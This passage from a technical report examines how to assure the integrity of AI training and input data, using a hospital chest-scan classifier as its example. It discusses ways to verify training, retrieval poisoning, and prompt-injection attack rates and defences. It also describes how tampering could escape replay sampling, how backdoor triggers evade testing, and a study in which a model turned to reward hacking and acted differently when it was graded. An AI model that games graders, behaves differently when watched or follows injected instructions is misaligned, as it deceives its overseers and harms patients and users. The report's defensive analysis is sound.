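Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that records every update as it happens. It works as follows:

1. Before each update, the software records fingerprints of the parameters, the batch of data and the optimiser's state (the running values that the training program uses to adjust its steps).
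2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and state.
3. It uses the recorded fingerprints to make a random choice about whether to replay the update, so the developer can't know in advance which updates it will check.
4. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The replays run on the developer's machine during training. The verifier only has to read the record and check that the replays succeeded, that each update starts where the previous one ended, and that the last update produces the released model.

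Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies them by a fixed matrix that produces a much smaller set of numbers. It also hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length in the training data. Anyone with a passage of text can calculate its hashes and search the record for them. If the developer kept the record honestly, the search can also show that a passage was not used, which a membership test can't do. But a paraphrase would have different hashes, and the verifier has to know which passage to look for. Liu and Sharma's public website partly addresses this by comparing the hashes with those of known collections of text and reporting how much of the training data matches.

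Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates replayed, the system increased the largest model's training time by up to 19% and its memory use by up to 11%. These measurements covered 100 million tokens of training. A model of that size would normally need about 40 billion, but the overhead per update should be similar in a longer run.

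Liu and Sharma report detecting, with near certainty, data that was added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough for a poisoning attack, but their tests spread the tampering evenly through training. If a developer tampers with *k* updates and the software replays a random 1% of all updates, the chance of escaping detection is about 0.99ᵏ. That is 8% for 250 updates but 99% for a single update. A single update of a large model can use millions of tokens, enough to hold 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each. It is unclear whether a backdoor learned in one update would survive the rest of training, and Liu and Sharma did not test this.

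The formula also assumes that every replay of a bad update reveals the problem. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker if a developer designs changes that don't alter the parameter fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried to make such changes to a 100-million-parameter model, but the fingerprint detected all the changes they report.

A bigger concern is that the program that signs the record runs on the developer's own computer. Its code is deliberately obscured, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter it or extract its secrets. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed, but they did not commission a professional security audit. In 2004, cryptographers broke an influential early design, cited by Liu and Sharma, for hiding keys in software. A company with months to work and a commercial incentive might do better than the agent. Liu and Sharma also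 describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obscured code, but their speed measurements are for the obscured-code version, which is faster.

### Trusted hardware, platforms and ledgers

With trusted hardware, the verifier relies on a chip instead of obscured software. The chip hashes the program it loads, protects the program's memory and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes its training data and the finished model, the signed result links the model to the data. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which sometimes fail. In 2018, researchers extracted signing keys of this kind from Intel processors.

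Another option is to have somebody else run the training. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits the data, model and settings to a platform, which trains the model and signs a list of hashes. The prototype handles image and tabular data. The engineer can't secretly swap the data after submitting them, but the verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform.

A ledger is much weaker evidence if developers fill it in themselves. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) proposes a blockchain for companies that sell regular deliveries of data. The buyer and seller both sign for each delivery, so neither can deny it later. The buyer then has until a deadline to register the hash of a model trained on that delivery. If the buyer misses the deadline, the deliveries stop.

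Oda concedes that the registered hash need not belong to a real model. A fake entry would cost about 3.5 cents at the fees Oda assumes for a low-cost blockchain. Oda replies that the buyer has signed the entry, so the seller can ask to see the model and hold the buyer responsible for a lie. But even if the model is real, the entry does not show which data the buyer used to train it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

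A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince a hospital that it carried out a computation correctly without showing it the scans or the model's parameters. The company first publishes commitments, which are short values that bind it to particular scans and parameters without revealing them. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them.

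The hospital can check the proof without repeating the training because random tests can detect false arithmetic with much less computation. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The hospital can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and check that *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes only three million, and a wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and hide the numbers involved.

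A proof that covers every step from known starting parameters to the finished model rules out undeclared data in between, without relying on a sample. It still can't show that the data are correct.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, and Liu and Sharma quote a time of less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per update for the image classifier VGG-11. If the chest-scan company made ten passes through its scans in batches of 128, it would make about 15,600 updates. Proving them would take between four hours and more than five months at these speeds. Fine-tuning may be a more practical place to start. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*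 (2026) notes that efficient fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model, and that developers can combine the proofs for individual steps into a single certificate.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well a finished model performs on a text, instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. A proof for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof does not show which data the developer used, so a model trained on undeclared data could pass. An auditor could use the method to run a membership test without seeing the parameters, though the test would have its usual weaknesses.

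### Noise, secrecy and scale

Developers can reduce rounding differences by replaying updates on the same hardware with the same compiled program, as Liu and Sharma do. *OVIG* instead compares gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters) and determines by experiment how much they may differ. Zero-knowledge systems usually avoid rounding differences by working with whole numbers. Liang and colleagues therefore prove results about a rounded copy of the model, which may differ slightly from the one users receive.

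Replay is harder to use when the training data must stay secret. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the training data and parameters and will keep them confidential, which hospitals may not accept for patients' scans. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide both, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Such proofs can also establish some facts about hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that a committed data set produced a model and then answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. The company could use such a system to prove how many of its scans are labelled as coming from children without showing the scans to anyone.

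None of these studies demonstrates a complete account of a frontier model's training. *OVIG* still describes cryptographic proofs as too computationally demanding for routine large-model training. Pierre Peigné and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. The chest-scan company has an easier task because its classifier is small. An auditor with access to the scans could replay the entire training, one stretch at a time, which would avoid the gaps left by sampling.

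| Method | What it can show | Whom or what to trust | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | Probable use of declared records | A verifier who sees the data and model | 1 billion parameters |
| Proof of learning | That selected stretches of the log are reproducible | The log, which developers can forge | Image classifiers |
| SciCheck | That most of the committed run took place as declared | An honest verifier and unpredictable sampling | 500,000 parameters |
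| Training Witnesses | Use or non-use of specific passages, unless tampering escapes the replays | The signing software and the starting parameters | 2 billion parameters |
| AIBoMGen | Which data and model the platform processed | The platform's operator | Prototype for images and tables |
| Attestream | That a buyer received data and registered a hash | The buyer's honesty about the model | 100 rounds of ledger entries |
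| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | That the committed data and starting parameters produced the model | The cryptography and the starting parameters | VGG-11 (Kaizen) |
| zkLLMPoT | How a committed model performs on chosen text, but not its training data | The cryptography and the auditor's choice of text | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |

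## The integrity of input data in use

Even a complete replay of the classifier's training covers only data that existed before the company finished training. The hospitals send the classifier new scans every day, long after a regulator has approved it. These scans have no baseline because no earlier versions of them exist. A scanner can sign each scan when it is made, but a faulty scanner will sign bad scans too. Other AI systems take in emails and web pages written by people the operator doesn't know.

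The company therefore has to argue that the system will stay acceptably safe whatever input it receives, not that all the input will be correct. It can argue that a check will catch bad input or that bad input can't do much harm. These safeguards can't depend on the model alone. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns designers not to rely on a model to detect a rise in its own error rate.

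### Sensors and records

A plausibility check compares an input with what is possible or likely. Suppose a scanner's files should give pixel width in millimetres, but a software update switches the unit to centimetres. A chest 300 mm wide now seems to measure 30 mm, and a simple rule can reject it. Unit errors are harder to catch when the wrong value is plausible. If a clerk types a weight of 150 pounds into a field for kilograms, a range check will accept it, although the patient weighs 68 kg. Comparing the entry with the patient's weight from last month would reveal the mistake.

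Redundancy means measuring the same thing more than once. With three speed sensors, software can use the middle reading, which stays reasonable if any one sensor fails. If each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a journey, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But if one in 20 of those failures comes from a cause that makes all three fail, such as ice, the chance is at least 50 in a million.

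Spoofing, or feeding a sensor a false signal, can also defeat identical sensors. Three satellite navigation receivers on a ship may all accept the same false signal and agree on the wrong position. Comparing their output with radar or a compass gives better protection, though an attacker who shifts the position slowly may stay within the comparison's tolerance. For medical images, the Safety-Critical Systems Club gives image integrity checks and the use of several classifiers as examples of safeguards. Classifiers trained on the same scans may share the same mistakes, so NCSC suggests varying their design and training data.

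A check can also fail when errors are more frequent than its designers expected. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a transceiver that broke and filled a data link between safety-critical systems with random noise. The receivers used parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks designed for occasional errors. Several noise messages a second passed as valid, and the resulting behaviour could have killed someone. A 16-bit check, for example, accepts about one random message in 65,536. That is negligible if errors are rare, but at 200,000 noise messages a second, about three would pass every second. A receiver should therefore also count the messages it rejects, and stop accepting data from the link when the count is high.

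### Retrieved documents and stored memory

Many systems built on language models look up documents before they answer. A common method turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, and gives the model the five documents whose lists are closest to the question's. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a document that the system will select. If the planted document is one of the five, it makes up about a fifth of the retrieved text, even if the collection holds a million others.

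Planted text can do harm even if it contains no instructions. For example, a page may give the wrong dose of a drug, and a hospital's assistant may repeat it. For questions about doses, the hospital can limit the search to its own approved guidelines, which have a baseline and can be hashed and signed. The open web has no such baseline. Requiring several sources to agree helps, but an attacker may be able to plant several.

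Some AI agents (systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks) save notes for later. An agent may copy text planted by an attacker into a note and act on it a month later, after the original page is gone. Each note therefore needs a record of everything the model had read before writing it. If somebody later finds a bad document, the operator can use these records to delete every note it might have affected.

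### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is indirect if the attacker puts the text in something the model will read, such as a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, NCSC, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it.

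The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives both together, in a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Training and special markers can make a model less likely to follow commands in a document, but David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem. He advises them to limit what a manipulated model can do and, if the remaining risk is too high, not to use a language model for the job.

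Measured attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker can try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. Injections written in advance succeeded on only 0.49–4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker that could revise its text over up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, the most robust of the seven, on 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and on 78.81–95.41% against the rest. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application, and not just to give a false answer, the rates were only 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. These lower rates offer little reassurance to a hospital whose assistant answers questions about patients, because a false answer is the danger there.

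Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.

Defences added to a model also look better against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies of adaptive attacks from 2025. One broke through each of the eight defences it tested more than half the time, and the other reported success rates above 90% against twelve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports lower success rates. Across defences on one small model, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the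 time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. Even with the best defence for each, adaptive attacks compromised the browser agent 74.1% of the time and the computer agent 69.8%.

Training a model on attacks can still be worthwhile. *SecPO* (2026) reports that such training cut attack success about tenfold and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. That might deter an attacker who wants to plant an advertisement, but not one who wants to redirect a large payment. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of one set of 140 attacks that still worked, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong in those cases.

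*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups by trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can work well when it is given the exact secrets to look for, but it has no comparable way to recognise a false diagnosis.

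### Biba's integrity model

In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba worked out how to stop untrusted data from corrupting trusted programs without having to recognise which data were bad. His model gives an integrity level to every subject, such as a running program, and every object, such as a file. Biba was concerned with both direct sabotage, in which one program overwrites another's files, and indirect sabotage, in which it supplies bad data that the other program then uses. He compared the first to attacking a person with a knife and the second to poisoning their food.

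Write I(*x*) for the integrity level of *x*. Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a subject *s* may

- read an object *o* only if I(*s*) ≤ I(*o*);
- change an object *o* only if I(*o*) ≤ I(*s*);
- call on another subject *t* only if I(*t*) ≤ I(*s*).

Suppose a program *s* reads file *o*₁ and then writes to file *o*₂. The first rule requires I(*s*) ≤ I(*o*₁) and the second requires I(*o*₂) ≤ I(*s*), so I(*o*₂) ≤ I(*o*₁). The same reasoning applies to every further step, so information can never reach a higher integrity level.

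Under this policy, an agent trusted to order drugs could not read an email from outside the hospital at all. Biba's low-water mark policy lets the agent read the email but then lowers its level to

I′(*s*) = min(I(*s*), I(*o*)).

The agent could still summarise the email but could no longer order drugs. MITRE concedes that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose access to files it needs by reading lower-integrity data, and only a restart restores its integrity level.

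A third option, the ring policy, lets a subject read anything and keep its integrity level, so the program itself must guard against bad data. An AI agent without special protection works in much the same way. Biba wanted engineers to verify that what such a program read would not corrupt it, which nobody can do for a large language model.

Like signatures, none of these policies can show that data are true.

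### Labelling data for AI agents

David C passes on the rule that when a language model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule closely resembles the low-water mark. Two 2025 designs, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, try to apply this idea while keeping the agent useful.

Both use a pattern proposed by the software developer Simon Willison. A planner model decides which tools to use, while a separate, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planner receives the text only as a variable that it can pass to a tool but can't read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that in CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

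*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as data move. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. The planner may read untrusted data, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and ordinary code outside the model then blocks it from taking risky actions such as payments. A second label records who may read each item, so the code can also stop the agent from sending private data to an outsider.

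Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails and create an appointment if one of them requests a meeting. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether there is a request and accept only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details in an envelope, which the planner sends to the calendar unopened. An attacker could cause a false appointment but could not turn the task into a bank transfer. (The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict answers in this way.)

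The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and never with the checks on. However, the researchers labelled every field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A hospital would not have a list of the fields attackers would use, and an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted could succeed. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. FIDES might therefore not stop a planted sentence from causing an agent to omit an allergy when it summarises a patient's records.

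The protection also reduced the number of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed between 16 and 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and with a stronger model, o1, the result for travel rose from 41% to 68%. Another part is inherent in the design, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

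Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly from Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair because real agents without such protection ask a person to approve each risky action. In their tests with the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every risky action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, their successor to FIDES. Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten.

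The researchers assumed that people would refuse any action caused by an attack, but a user who overlooks one planted job among the ten will authorise it with the rest. However, people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without checking them, so fewer requests may get more careful answers.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that label tracking can slow agents down considerably, and that designers still need sound rules for when to relax a label. Results for other safeguards outside the model are promising but limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's use of tools. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, but according to the study, its adaptive attack may have been weak.

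### Inputs unlike the training data

Input data can be unsuitable even when it is accurate and supplied without malice, as a child's scan can be for a classifier trained only on adults. One of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives is that a system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training inputs, so the system needs some way to recognise such inputs or limit the harm they do.

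The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a new scan resembles its training data. A classifier with two possible answers has to divide 100% between "urgent" and "routine" even if the input is a photograph of a cat, and it may well assign 97% to one of them. A better method is to compare the values that the model computes internally for the new scan with those for its training scans. The software can measure the average distance to the ten nearest training scans and flag the new scan if that distance is above a limit.

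Suppose the company sets the limit so that the software flags 1% of ordinary adult scans, and that this catches 80% of children's scans. If a hospital sends 1,000 adult scans and five children's scans in a week, the software will flag about 14, of which four are from children. A radiologist can easily check 14 scans, but the classifier will still process one child's scan as if it were an adult's. A simple rule based on the patient's recorded age would catch all five if the ages are right. The company should use both, since the age rule can't recognise an unfamiliar scanner or an unusual disease.

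### Systems that keep learning

Some systems continue to learn from the data they receive in use, so an attacker who can supply input can also poison future training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, is the best-known example. Users sent it abusive messages, it began posting abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

NCSC defines continual learning as any case in which data collected in operation affect a model's behaviour. By that definition, an agent that saves notes is learning even though its parameters never change. NCSC advises developers to filter the new data, record each update, and treat a retrained model as a new one that may need the same tests as the original. Retraining can make a model fail at tasks it used to do correctly, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Developers can run the new version alongside the old one before releasing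 it, and should be able to return to an earlier version if they find poisoned or mislabelled data.

They also have to choose what to compare each update with. Suppose the chest-scan company retrains its classifier every month and accepts a new version if the share of urgent scans it catches is no more than half a percentage point lower than the last version's. After twelve updates, the classifier could be six points worse even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the one the regulator approved would reveal the decline.

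Feedback from users can be misleading too. If radiologists correct only the scans that the classifier marks "urgent", the company will learn about the classifier's false alarms but not about the emergencies it missed. Retraining on those corrections could make the classifier less likely to mark any scan urgent.

### When rejecting bad data is dangerous

Most of these checks end by rejecting data, which is safe only if the system can operate without it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a hazard study from 2020 in which the system detected and rejected bad data as intended, but the team had not considered what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

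An aircraft can't stop in mid-air when its speed readings become unreliable. On Air France flight 447 in June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot correctly disconnected when the readings no longer agreed. Valid readings returned within about a minute, but the pilots were not ready to fly without them and were already losing control of the aircraft. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

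Attackers can exploit a safeguard of this kind by sending bad data. Someone who can't make the classifier give a wrong answer may still be able to make it reject every scan. The same applies to an agent that stops work whenever it encounters untrusted text.

The worst response to a scan the classifier rejects would be to leave it in a queue that nobody reads. Sending it straight to a radiologist is safer, but the hospitals then need enough radiologists. At one minute per scan, a radiologist can read 60 an hour. If each of the three hospitals takes 40 scans an hour, one radiologist on call could cover a fault at a single hospital, but not a faulty software update that makes the classifier reject scans from all three.

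## The data integrity argument in an assurance case

The company now has a signed manifest, an audit of its labels, a replay of its training and a rota for reading rejected scans. A regulator can do little with these separately, so the company has to state in the assurance case which claim each result supports and what would follow if the result were wrong.

### How AMLAS attaches data to the safety claim

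A central claim in AMLAS, a method by Hawkins and colleagues for writing the safety case of a learned component, is G2.2, that the model satisfies its safety requirements. For the chest-scan classifier, one requirement might be to catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs. Engineers support G2.2 with tests of the finished model. Hawkins and colleagues list the data as context for G2.2, next to the model itself, rather than among the supporting claims. They put a small black square on the link to the data. The square, called an assurance claim point, marks where the reader needs a separate argument for confidence in what the link leads to.

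If the label audit turns out to be worthless, G2.2 may still be true, because the model may still catch 90% of collapsed lungs. The company has only lost one of its reasons for believing that it does. Hawkins and colleagues accept that good data can't guarantee a safe model, and ask developers to show only that the data make one possible.

The separate argument starts from claim G3.1, that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it. G3.2 is that the data requirements are good enough for developers to build a model that meets its safety requirements, and the evidence is a written justification. G3.3 is that the development, test and verification data all meet the data requirements. Engineers argue this for each type of requirement, using the results of their checks and a log of the decisions they made when collecting and processing the data.

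The pattern covers relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, so it addresses whether data are correct and representative, but it has no separate claim that they are unaltered. Developers could add one, but the checks that Hawkins and colleagues suggest for accuracy are reviewing how people collected the data, having experts look at a sample, and drawing on several sources. None of these compares the data with a baseline. A note on security advises developers to treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. A poisoned label that marks an emergency scan as routine meets that condition, so a careful team can use the note to bring tampering into the safety case, although a team in a hurry can also use it to leave tampering to the IT department.

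The data pattern also has no claim that developers trained the model on the data they describe.

### Six premises for the chest scans

A fuller argument needs six premises. The first two correspond to G3.2 and G3.3, and the other four deal with alteration, training, leftover errors and use. Here they are as a claim tree for the classifier, with invented results:

- **D0:** The data behind the classifier are good enough for sorting adult patients' scans at the three hospitals.
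  - **D1:** The data requirements are right for the hazards. *Evidence:* Three radiologists listed 12 ways in which the classifier could delay an emergency, and at least one data requirement addresses each.
  - **D2:** The accepted data meet the requirements. *Evidence:* An independent radiologist found no wrong labels in a random sample of 3,000, so with 95% confidence at most 200 of the 200,000 are wrong. The set has 2,000 collapsed lungs and at least 300 scans for every combination of sex, adult age band and scanner type.
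  - **D3:** Nobody changed the data without authority between acceptance and training. *Evidence:* Eight recorded versions lead from the signed baseline to the set that the training program loaded, and its Merkle root matches the copy that the hospitals hold.
  - **D4:** The company trained the model on these data and no others. *Evidence:* An auditor replayed all 15,600 updates.
  - **D5:** Errors that remain undetected would not cause hazardous behaviour. *Evidence:* The company relabelled 200 collapsed lungs as "routine" and retrained the model. The share of collapsed lungs it caught fell from 94% to 92%.
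  - **D6:** Inputs in use stay within what the company assumed. *Evidence:* The software rejects scans of patients under 18 and sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist.

The premises depend on each other. The radiologist audited files on a disk, and her result applies to the model only if those files did not change before training and the company trained on them. The number of scans relabelled in D5, 200, comes from the error bound in D2, so a weaker audit would require a harsher retraining test. The result of that test was 92% on 1,000 collapsed lungs, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the lower end is just above the required 90%.

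A reviewer looking for defeaters would begin with the list of hazards, because a condition nobody thought of has no data requirement. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These models are very sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which change with the number of free beds. The radiologists could easily have left something similar off their list, such as a hospital that scans only its sickest patients when it is short of staff. The company can't prove the list is complete. Its best reply is to sort the model's mistakes by every field in the scans' records, even those nobody thought important, and to add a data requirement whenever the mistakes cluster. Returning to earlier stages in this way is part of AMLAS.

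The strongest defeater for the label audit is a blind spot that the auditor shares with the original labellers. To check for one, the company needs a source of truth other than the chest X-ray, such as a CT scan from the same day, which shows a small collapsed lung much more clearly. But doctors order CT scans mostly for doubtful or serious cases, so the patients who had one are not a random sample. The comparison can therefore reveal a shared mistake but can't supply an error rate for all 200,000 labels.

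An insider with the right permissions is the main threat to D3. Because the hospitals hold their own copy of the final root, nobody at the company can secretly replace the data later. But a harmful change could still get through if two colleagues mistakenly approved it before the root was computed. D3 would still be true, since it only rules out unauthorized changes. The company should therefore audit the last version of the data as well as the first.

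Even a complete replay can miss influences not in the manifest, such as a backdoor hidden in the random starting numbers. This defeater fails if the auditor chooses those numbers and the company trains from scratch. If the company started from downloaded weights, replaying its own updates cannot establish D4 as worded, and the company would have to reword it as "these data, and whatever the supplier of the weights used".

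D5 is the weakest premise. There are about 10⁶⁸⁵ ways to choose 200 scans out of 200,000, and the company tested one of them. Its choice was sensible, because the 200 wrong labels affect only 0.1% of the data but 10% of the collapsed lungs. An attacker would probably choose differently, for instance by adding the same mark to all 200 scans to act as a trigger. The company needs a safeguard that works whichever scans are wrong, such as partition-and-vote training or the rule that a radiologist reads every "routine" scan within four hours. A planted mark works only if somebody also puts it on a patient's scan, which makes the attack harder, but an attacker can avoid this difficulty by using a natural feature such as a pacemaker as the trigger.

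Inputs can also leave the assumed range without looking unusual. Hawkins and colleagues note that a model's performance may vary between configurations of the same X-ray machine, so developers have to specify which configurations they allow. A software update may therefore leave a hospital using a scanner in an unapproved configuration. If each scan's file records the software version, the classifier can reject scans from versions that the company has not tested. Detecting changes that the file does not record still requires regular tests on newly labelled scans.

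### What the supplier's scans do to the case

The random sample of 3,000 included about 750 of the supplier's 50,000 scans. Suppose the supplier delivers compressed images with no patient history, and the auditor can recognise only half of the wrong labels on them. If *H* of the hospitals' labels and *S* of the supplier's are wrong, the chance that she finds no errors is roughly

exp(−0.015*H* − 0.0075*S*).

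This chance is 5% when the exponent is about −3. If all the wrong labels are on the supplier's scans, 400 labels could be wrong. So the company can no longer claim that at most 200 are wrong, and its retraining test with 200 errors no longer covers the worst case.

If the auditor reads another 750 of the supplier's scans and finds no errors, the bound returns to 200, after about twelve and a half hours of work. A second reading of all 50,000 would take about 830 hours, or half a working year. The company could justify the expense because these scans carry the highest data safety assurance level. But the auditor cannot learn from reading them which scans the supplier left out, or whether its patients resemble those of the three hospitals.

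The supplier also weakens D3. The hospitals signed their lists when the scans left their own systems, so the record of changes goes back almost to the scanner. The supplier signed its list after it had bought the scans from others, converted them and labelled them, and the company can't see what happened before that. D3 as worded is still true of these scans, but it covers much less of their history. If the supplier sends a file of 1,200 "corrected" labels six months later, the company can record and sign the change, but whoever approves it has nothing to compare the new labels with.

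To repair both premises, the company should ask for the original radiology reports, the names of the hospitals that made the scans, and hash lists signed by those hospitals. Hawkins and colleagues likewise want developers who reuse a data set to explain why it suits the new setting, and warn that its labels may need further checks even when its makers documented their work.

If the supplier refuses, the company can drop the 50,000 scans and train on the hospitals' 150,000. Suppose the new model catches 93% of collapsed lungs instead of 94%. Removing the weakest evidence seems worth that drop for a classifier used only at those three hospitals. The company would need to repeat its tests, and it would have less reason to expect good results at a fourth hospital.

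Keeping the supplier's scans and excluding some patients from the claim would not be enough. All 200,000 scans adjust the same parameters, so a fault in the supplier's scans can affect a patient who resembles nobody in them. But if the company trains one version with the supplier's scans and one without, it can have a radiologist examine the scans on which the two versions disagree, which show where the supplier's data make a difference.

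### Is testing the model enough?

Many developers would consider most of this work unnecessary. The classifier harms patients only through its behaviour, and testers can measure its behaviour directly. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. A model trained on messy data that passes a hard test is surely better than one trained on perfect data that fails it. AMLAS itself supports G2.2 with test results.

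Verification data can also be mislabelled, and a model can learn to miss the same cases its labellers missed. If the same radiologists labelled the training and verification scans and overlooked 4% of the urgent ones, a model that also misses those scans and appears to catch 94% of urgent scans really catches about 90%. A larger verification set labelled by the same people would reduce the margin of error but not correct the overestimate. Hawkins and colleagues therefore apply their data argument to the verification data too.

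Testing is also poor at finding hidden triggers. If a trigger appears naturally in one scan in a million, 10,000 verification scans have a 1% chance of including it. If an attacker adds the trigger to scans only after the regulator has approved the classifier, the verification scans won't include it. A language model can also acquire a trigger that nobody planted. This happened in an August 2026 Anthropic study by Qi and others, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model did no worse than the ordinary version. It refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be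 graded and making a grader clearly visible.

The researchers found this fault by testing, which supports the use of tests. But they had a reason to try adding a grader because they knew the model had learned from badly graded tasks. A tester who knew nothing about the training data could have run only the ordinary tests and missed the fault.

OpenAI depends heavily on testing but accepts in *How we measure alignment* that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The evidence on this is mixed. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though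 they didn't accurately predict how often a model would misbehave.

The objection is strongest for ordinary accidental faults in training data. Testing the model on a large set of scans from the three hospitals, labelled by independent experts, will reveal most faults that affect many patients, including faults that an audit of the training data would miss. Nobody has a formula for converting a rate of wrong labels into a number of missed emergencies, so the company had to retrain and test its model to see what 200 errors would do. With 830 hours of a radiologist's time, the company would probably learn more about everyday mistakes by labelling 50,000 new test scans than by rereading the supplier's scans. When the maker of a downloaded model won't disclose the training data, tests may be nearly all the evidence a buyer can get.

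### Frontier models

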